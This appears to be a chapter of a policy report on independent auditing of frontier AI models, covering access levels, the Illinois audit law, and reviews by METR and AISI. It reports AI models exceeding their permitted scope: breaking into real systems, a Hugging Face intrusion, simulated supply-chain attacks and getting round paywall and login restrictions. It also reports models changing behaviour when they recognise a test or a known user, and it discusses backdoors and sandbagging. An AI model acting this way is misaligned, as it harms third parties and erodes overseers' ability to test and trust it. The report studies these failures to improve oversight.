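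Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models before release. In pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic, they got deeper access than most private assessors get. AISI publishes more about its methods and findings than other government bodies, so much of what outsiders know about government testing comes from AISI.

In one of OpenAI's three forms of outside assessment, independent evaluation, the assessors bring their own tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave them early versions of the model, some with safeguards removed, and let several groups read the model's written-out reasoning. OpenAI says reading the reasoning let assessors identify scheming or deliberately poor test performance that the model's answers alone might not have revealed.

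In a methodology review, assessors examine the developer's own tests and the conclusions it drew from them. This suits work that outsiders can't afford to repeat, but the assessors depend on the developer to show them everything relevant.

In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their own field. OpenAI had a panel of experts devise biological scenarios and test them on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that answer any request. The experts then scored how much the models' guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. This is a good way to judge whether advice that looks alarming would be useful in a laboratory, though the scores are still the experts' opinions.

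### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests through the developer's service, a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and anything the developer conceals |
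| AAL-2 | Months or more | Repeats of the developer's tests, internal records, staff interviews | Problems in systems nobody sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Access to every model and decision, constant monitoring | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

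After an AAL-1 audit of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, the auditor might report that the model gave no useful help with the virus in three weeks of testing. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the developer ran the virus tests it described and followed its own rules when it released the model. At AAL-3, the auditor could rule out large undisclosed training runs. Only an AAL-4 conclusion would be reliable if the developer had been trying hard to cheat.

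Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Heron would earn its developer $200 million, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a product like that. Access is harder to get. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, the deepest access they knew of consisted of tests through the developer's service, the model's written-out reasoning, versions of the model without safeguards, some internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Assessors rarely had more than a few weeks, and sometimes only days. They had to take most of what the company told them at face value, so Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of the time at AAL-1.

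An AAL-1 audit also covers only one system, so a correct conclusion can still mislead. Suppose the public version of Heron passes, but the developer's staff use another version with fewer safeguards and access to more of the company's computers. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat the result for the public version as a verdict on the whole company.

### How outsiders changed a test of gpt-oss

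In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone could download and retrain. Its own staff tried to retrain the model to the High level of biological or hacking capability in OpenAI's safety framework, to find out whether a malicious user could do so. Few outsiders have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors, including METR, to criticise its methods and results over several weeks. METR (2025) published a summary of its advice.

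OpenAI changed the retraining process in response and published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, with its reasons for rejecting others. This is good evidence that outside reviewers can improve a developer's test, but the reviewers worked from the material OpenAI sent them, and OpenAI decided which advice to take.

### Models that outgrow the tests

METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. It also sometimes misread detailed instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few sufficiently hard tasks.

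When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 less than three months later, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had access to the model for 10 business days and ran a few tests of its own. It did the work unpaid and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before it went into the system card (METR, 2026).

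In the second case, METR made its own judgment, but most of the evidence came from the company it was judging. If models keep becoming too capable for outsiders' tests, more outside evaluations will probably depend on company evidence.

### Second opinions from inside the companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot during those months in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026).

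That conclusion is a judgment about what could happen, and METR hadn't caught any agents doing it. But testing a product just before release would miss this danger, because these models were already in use inside the companies. The pilot is also unusual in covering four competitors at once.

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders criticise its reasoning in public. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low. METR asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review were revised several times. In March 2026 METR (2026) found that the evidence in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 was mostly presented clearly.

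METR was much more critical of another report two months later. In February 2026 Anthropic had assessed the risks of AI automating its own research, partly by surveying its employees about how they used its models. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and wording, and because people find such effects hard to estimate. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. These problems weakened Anthropic's argument for the models' safety but did not show that the models were dangerous.

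Anthropic published another risk report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in mid-July, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a disagreement can matter even when both sides think the present risk is low, because the developer's duties depend on whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR published its view on 5 November, almost four months after the date it was assessing.

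For that review, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was starting to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. That access goes beyond anything Brundage and colleagues found a year earlier and resembles AAL-2 in some respects.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions affected important evidence. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on a question it found difficult, without seeing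 most of the key evidence.

Reviewers' access can vary a lot even for a single document. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR using only the report itself. Anthropic had the right to veto that review but didn't use it. A reader told only that METR had "reviewed" both parts would not know how different the two reviews were.

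### A simulated company network

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. From 10 to 13 November 2026, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on it, with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off.

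In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model broke into the test network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78^12 is about 0.05).

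But that rate applies only to this network, and a configuration error by AISI let the models skip a stage of the attack they were meant to complete. The network also had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and it was smaller and simpler than most companies' networks, as Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would succeed against a company with a security team. The comparison between models is less affected, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

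AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the Critical level of the company's framework. OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra that rating in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released the model on 3 September, and had given GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at its launch in mid-November. In this case, an outside evaluator confirmed a developer's severe assessment of its own models.

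Irregular, another outside assessor, had been less alarmed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but hadn't successfully attacked fully hardened targets. The two assessors used different targets, and AISI's mistake made its target easier, so the findings don't strictly conflict. But OpenAI could have quoted Irregular if it had wanted to give Astra a lower rating. A developer that can choose its assessors, or which of their findings to quote, can make a model look safer without anyone writing anything false.

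AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations, and the model attacked simulated open-source software projects in 29.2% of them, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. No real systems were involved. When OpenAI released Astra a few weeks earlier, it described the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be correct, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still behave badly fairly often, and a customer would want to know both.

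### Attacks on real systems

Several incidents in 2026 involved real computers, which makes them a harder test of self-assessment than any simulation. In one, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR published what it called a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

On 7 August, OpenAI stated that its then-unreleased model Astra played no part in the intrusion. It had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High rather than Critical. If one of those models was responsible, the incident shows that a model below a developer's top level of concern can still do real damage when the controls around it fail. Somebody therefore has to check those controls as well as rate what the model can do.

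Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three cases, all during hacking tests that an outside partner had built. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the partner's setup had connected it to the open internet.

Anthropic found the three cases itself by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

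This is evidence for both self-assessment and independent audit. No outside assessor has the records or the computing power to run a search of that size without the developer's help. But Anthropic's first search missed an incident that was already six months old. The incident came to light because METR was about to look, so METR made a difference without having to find anything itself.

AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a hacking test, as was standard at the time, and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI observed this and published a report on 4 August. In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and an independent report appeared on AISI's website. AISI no longer allows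 internet access by default in such tests.

So the AISI incident and the four that Anthropic found all happened during outsiders' tests. More outside testing means more organisations running powerful models with the safeguards off, and each of them has to contain the model properly. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has improved its own containment and monitoring and developed practices for outside evaluators. It also blames two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards, so its self-assessment had identified the faults without preventing the incidents.

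In October Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or a login token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic itself found and investigated the cases, and judged that they had caused minimal harm. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but didn't name the organisations publicly.

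An assessor who could only send Claude prompts would never have learned about these cases, because finding them took access to records of what the model had done during Anthropic's own work. Letting an outsider search those records regularly may therefore be a useful reform. This would be closer to AAL-3 than to the tests most assessors run now.

### Has an outside finding stopped a release?

None of the evaluations described here stopped a release. The advice on gpt-oss changed a test, and METR's reviews challenged Anthropic's reasoning after the company had finished its reports. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but its examples are of better methods and additional evidence.

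The published findings are hard to generalize from because developers decide who tests their models and when. Brundage and colleagues report that at the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside assessors, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testing without naming the testers. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. The published cases therefore come mostly from two companies that volunteered. If those companies are more careful than the rest, outsiders would have found more faults elsewhere, and the record understates how useful outside testing could be.

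Publication is selective too. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors regardless of what they find, but its sample contracts require them to get the company's written approval before publishing. The contracts also treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. If an assessor's findings kept a model from being released, the assessor would need OpenAI's permission to tell anyone why.

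## What limits an outside audit of a frontier model

Even an auditor who is free to publish anything needs enough access, time and skill to reach a sound conclusion. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors of advanced AI had too little access. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than send prompts and read the answers.

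### What each kind of access can reveal

An auditor can find flaws in a model by reading its outputs but can't rule them out that way, because nobody can try every prompt. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, has a backdoor, meaning that someone tampered with its training so that it drops its safeguards whenever a prompt contains a secret four-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^16 possible phrases. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 300,000 years.

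According to *AI Integrity* (2026), tests that examine a model's internal workings can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss. Examining those workings is expensive for models with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. The paper recommends combining such tests with checks of the training data.

An auditor with full access to the weights can also calculate how a small change to a prompt would change the model's answer. A program can then use these calculations to search for prompts that cause failures. Casper and colleagues point out that many of the prompts it finds look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on open-weight models, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. Criminals can do the same, so an auditor who only writes prompts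 by hand may be using weaker methods than a real attacker.

Access to a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to users' politics. Reading the answers might turn up examples, but finding none would prove little. If a program that reads the model's internal activity can't detect whether a user has claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to match. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

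| Access to | What an auditor can learn | What an auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Which of the chosen prompts cause failures | Rare failures and backdoors |
| Written-out reasoning | Whether the model refused, held back or lacked the ability | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Weights and internal activity | Weaknesses to stronger attacks, abilities that retraining brings out | What most of the numbers do |
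| Training data | Dangerous or illegal material, signs of tampering | What the model learned from the data |
| Staff and records | How the developer made its decisions, which results it left out | Anything nobody recorded or will admit |

Casper and colleagues call the last two kinds "outside-the-box" access. They cite audits that found child sexual abuse material nobody had noticed in widely used training datasets. Knowing the results of a developer's internal tests also helps auditors focus on what those tests left out.

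Documents alone may not help an auditor much. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a Scientific American article from September 2026, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He is exaggerating, but an employee can quickly explain which documents matter.

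*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which carries less risk than deeper access and lets auditors use the same methods on any model. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, which probably depends on the harm. An auditor could learn a lot about whether Heron treats job applicants fairly by submitting thousands of matched applications and comparing the outputs, but outputs would reveal much less about a backdoor.

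### Theft and secure access

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and anyone who steals the weights gets the result of that investment (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026). Partial access can also leak secrets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design.

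Auditors can do a lot without a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run their own tests on the developer's servers, through software that never releases the weights. Auditors could also develop tests on a mock model that they can examine freely, then submit those tests to be run on the real one. For unrestricted access, they could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

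Casper and colleagues add that developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, who may carry more know-how to a competitor than an auditor would. That is a fair point about trade secrets, but every additional person with access gives hackers another target. Secure enclaves, the isolated hardware that Tlaie and Farrell recommend, might eventually reduce that risk. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI have tried them, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

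In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation unfeasible. Nineteen months later, Anthropic had started giving METR's team access similar to an employee's, and was also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's willingness to grant access probably changed more than the technology did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that evaluators who work inside a company can get deeper access under stronger security controls.

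Developers still decide how much access outside assessors get. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

Working inside a company can also make auditors less independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors a place alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo worries that auditors who join the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends.

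AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed several organisations at once and let them publish their disagreements. The signatories also want evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. Embedding several teams would make capture less likely, but they could all lose access if the company ended the scheme.

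### Models that respond to who is asking

Deeper access won't produce reliable results if a model behaves differently for its auditors. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce, one of the non-profit assessors, in which they gave Claude the same tasks and changed only the user's identity. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which includes a logged-in user's email address in the text the model reads, and added a short note on the user's name and job.

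The 280 identities formed four equal groups: famous people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude's tasks were unrelated to who was asking. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that were close to harmful.

On average, the effects were small. Compared with ordinary Americans, famous people in AI made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the hard problems. Claude also graded answers lower, by 0.11 points out of 10. Invented employees of the same organisations had a similar but weaker effect, so an auditor's employer might influence the results even if the model has no other information about the auditor.

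Some individuals had much larger effects. Claude's confidence in its predicted behaviour fell by 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from her, and 14 points more likely when they came from Emily Bender, a linguist. The researchers stress that these results reflect nothing about the people named, and they found no evidence that any of them had sought special treatment.

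The researchers then tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families. It lowered confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. But when they tested all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest overall effect and Askell came 45th. An auditor therefore can't measure the effect on one model and apply the same correction to others.

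These shifts are probably too small to change the verdict of most audits. The study mainly measured how models described themselves, graded answers and handled borderline requests. It didn't test how well they performed dangerous tasks. Several pilot tasks with more objective answers showed no effect.

More worryingly, the effect is getting harder to detect. GLM-4.6 mentioned recognising the user in its written reasoning in 64% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. Auditors can reduce the problem by using ordinary-looking accounts and repeating important tests under different names, but they can't rely on the model's reasoning to show whether it has recognised them.

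### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise a test from its content. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested, including in a test for political flattery that the evaluators called "somewhat clumsy".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. It asked each model which of 746 records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests and which came from real use. The main score is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. The benchmark builds on one from 2025 by Needham and colleagues, who found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model worked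 as an agent.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice by themselves, if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo, cited in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), provides direct evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. The model took more covert actions when researchers suppressed thoughts about being tested in its reasoning, and fewer when they added such thoughts. A clean audit result may therefore partly reflect the model's belief that it is being tested. This weakens a claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice.

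Chiodo told Krywko that auditors have to find a way to sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking." But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, isn't convinced by having people check a random sample of conversations, because it doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

Each of them is right about a different task. Real conversations are the best evidence of what a released model is doing now, and the hacking incidents that Anthropic found in its own transcripts show how much they can reveal. But if Heron's developer plans to let it control laboratory equipment for the first time, there are no real conversations to sample. Random samples also tend to miss rare failures, which are often the ones that matter most. Auditors will need both methods, and even together these can miss a new danger that appears only when the model believes the situation is real.

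Access to a model's internals may help close that gap. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers weakened or strengthened patterns of internal activity linked to test awareness and saw safety-related behaviour change. An auditor could run Heron's tests with and without that activity and compare the results. Even then, the auditor couldn't be sure they had found every way Heron might recognise a test. Steinhardt told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

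### Why an auditor may underrate a model

Changing the scaffolding around a model can substantially change its test score. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems have to work out unfamiliar games, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with scaffolding adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard scaffolding. Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

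The gap is even larger for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with one setup and 98.6% with the other at maximum reasoning effort, and 17.5% and 98.0% at low effort. The better results also cost less to produce. An auditor who used the weaker setup at low effort would have reported less than a fifth of the score the model could achieve.

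When a test measures a dangerous ability, the higher score usually matters more, because criminals can adapt their software too. Suppose Heron's developer promises extra safeguards if the model can solve 60% of a set of laboratory problems. In a week, an auditor gets it to solve 45%. A team of biologists with a month and better software could have got it to solve 70%. The auditor's figure is accurate for that setup, but it leads to the wrong decision about safeguards.

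Other obstacles skew results in the same direction. If Heron refuses a question, the auditor may not be able to tell whether it could have answered. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on how many prompts an outsider can send may leave too few results for a firm conclusion. A model might also perform badly on purpose.

Developers can remove some of these obstacles. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning, a version without the usual safeguards, and a guide to setting up Codex, its programming tool. METR still found that its measurement of how long a task the model could handle depended heavily on how METR processed the results. Auditors can partly address this by testing several setups and reporting the full range of results. But someone may later build a better harness, so even a thorough search gives only a lower limit on what a model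 can do.

Auditors can overrate models too. *The Evaluation Differential* describes how a model can recognise a published test and look up the answers. The model's score then partly measures its skill at finding answers.

Question wording is another source of error. UK AISI tested whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask. Among 17 text models, the rate of admission ranged from 8% to 92%. Phrasing explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, compared with 10–18% for the model. An auditor who asked every model the same few questions could easily rank them wrongly.

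### Little time, and findings that expire

Many of these problems get worse when auditors have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They think evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. MindStudio, an AI software company, reports that Apollo's testing of GPT-6 Astra lasted three days. Under a European code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests.

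An assessor can decline to reach a conclusion. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Apollo provided no formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Apollo's refusal was more useful to readers than a hurried assessment would have been, but Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment.

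Longer tests conflict with release schedules. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and a test of 20 business days would take up four of those weeks. Charnock and colleagues add that the developer may still be changing the model during the test, so the auditor could end up testing a different version from the one released.

Starting the audit earlier would help with this, and also with dangers that arise before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development. GovAI recommends continuous assessment inside the company, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessment would begin with how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents are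 allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned.

An audit that is correct when published can also become misleading a few weeks later. If a developer released a new model every ten weeks, an annual audit of one model would describe the newest model for only about a fifth of the year.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each finding lists the conditions it depends on and lapses when one of them changes. Heron's certificate might list the model version, the filter that screens its conversations, and its lack of internet access. If the developer connected Heron to the internet, the certificate would lapse until an auditor had reviewed the change.

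Small changes are harder to handle. The developer might retrain Heron slightly to make it more polite, and nobody could be certain that its answers about viruses hadn't changed. If every adjustment required a new audit, auditors couldn't keep up. If only major releases required one, small changes could add up to a large one without an audit, as happened with the medical devices that the FDA cleared by comparison with earlier devices. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus yet on how big a change should trigger a new review. Automatic tests after each update could catch many problems with little effort, but only the kinds that someone has written a test for.

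### Too few auditors and no agreed pass mark

Chiodo argues that if a development role has no counterpart on the audit team, nobody can audit that role. A full team would therefore need specialists in model training, security and biology, among other fields, and many of them could earn far more elsewhere.

Rules on independence shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts own shares in frontier developers. They would bar experts from leading an audit of a company whose shares those experts hold directly, but would allow them a limited role if they disclose their holdings. In other industries, getting 10% or 15% of income from a single client often raises concerns about an auditor's independence. A firm that earned all its income equally from six frontier developers would get about 17% from each, which is above both thresholds.

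Specialist firms can combine their staff for a large audit, with one firm responsible for the result. Better pay and training would increase the supply of auditors over time. A sudden legal requirement for audits could worsen the shortage of good auditors at first, because demand would rise faster than supply.

Auditors also need criteria for passing, but Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI has none that are both generally accepted and detailed enough. Two competent auditors could agree that Heron gave 12 useful answers about the virus and still disagree on whether it should pass.

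Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that auditors could start without a general standard by trying to verify or disprove the developer's own safety claims. This is practical, and it would expose a developer that claims more than its evidence supports. But a developer could respond by claiming less, so someone other than the developer eventually has to decide which claims it must make.

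Poorly chosen criteria can also do harm. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital rights group CDT, warns that badly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people." A fixed pass mark also gives developers a reason to train models for the test. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep or train on auditors' test material. Auditors could also hide distinctive text in that material and later check whether a new model has learned it.

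### What money and law can't fix

Money and law could greatly improve auditors' access, time and staffing. Anthropic announced METR's new access about a month after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators access, which suggests that a law could require similar access fairly quickly. A law could also set minimum testing periods and protect auditors who publish unfavorable findings. Governments or the industry could pay for secure rooms, computing power and training, though new auditors would still take years to gain experience.

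A legislature can set the pass mark only in part, by deciding how much risk of an epidemic is acceptable. Scientists have to estimate how much risk a model poses if it gives 12 useful answers.

Even an unlimited budget wouldn't guarantee that an auditor could reliably find the upper limit of a model's abilities, or learn how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. Suppose Heron's auditor has all the access, time and staff it wants, and catches every flaw that shows up in its tests. With the earlier numbers, a pass justifies release only if the auditor catches at least about 65% of flawed models. The auditor would fall short if more than about 35% of flawed models behaved well because they recognised the tests.

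Better access is still worth having now, because many of the experiments that might solve this problem require researchers to examine and alter a model's internal activity. For the most capable closed models, only the developers and the few outsiders they choose can do that.

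## What laws and agreements now require of outside auditors

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, though the duty doesn't begin until 2028. California and New York had already passed frontier model laws, but these rely on disclosure. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the usual duties under such laws, including publishing risk assessments and system cards and reporting incidents.

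Under the California law, SB 53, a large developer must say how much outside evaluators contributed to its assessment of a new model. It could comply by reporting that nobody outside the company had tested the model. Disclosure still has some value, because state lawyers, journalists and employees can compare a published commitment with the company's conduct. But most of them couldn't check a claim about Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, without seeing the company's records.

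### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year have to hire an auditor. The revenue threshold spares startups a cost they might struggle to bear, but it would also exempt a young company that raised billions from investors and trained a dangerous model before selling anything.

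The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count. Heron's developer could therefore argue that the model's 12 useful answers about the virus added nothing to what is already in a library, and an auditor would need to know a good deal of biology to judge that claim.

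Each year the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements. The main one is to publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and risks from the company's own use of its models. The law doesn't set the thresholds. If the framework allowed Heron's developer to release any model that gave fewer than 50 useful answers, an auditor could confirm that Heron gave 12 and report full compliance. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have real authority. Readers may learn more from that assessment than from the verdict on compliance.

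The Illinois rule bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year, so most of the incentive to write a lenient report remains. Pollution auditors in Gujarat wrote lenient reports even without contracts that rewarded them for it, because they knew what their clients wanted.

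The law is stronger on access. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. To protect secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on site and forbid copying and note-taking. The law doesn't mention access to the model itself, so an auditor who wants to run its own tests on Heron would have to argue that the tests are necessary for checking compliance. The auditor's report does have to describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed.

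The developer must publish the report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials also get the redacted version, and the developer can make the same redactions if they ask for access to the report. FDA reviewers, by contrast, work from the raw data of a drug trial.

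A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Without a fine, Heron's developer gained from releasing it whenever the chance of a flaw was below 20%. If the developer were certain to pay a $3 million fine for the release, that threshold would fall to 19.7%.

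The fines are therefore too small to deter a developer by themselves. An audit that exposed a broken promise could do more damage through press coverage, customers' reactions and later lawsuits under other laws. That risk also gives developers a reason to write frameworks so vague that nobody can prove a violation.

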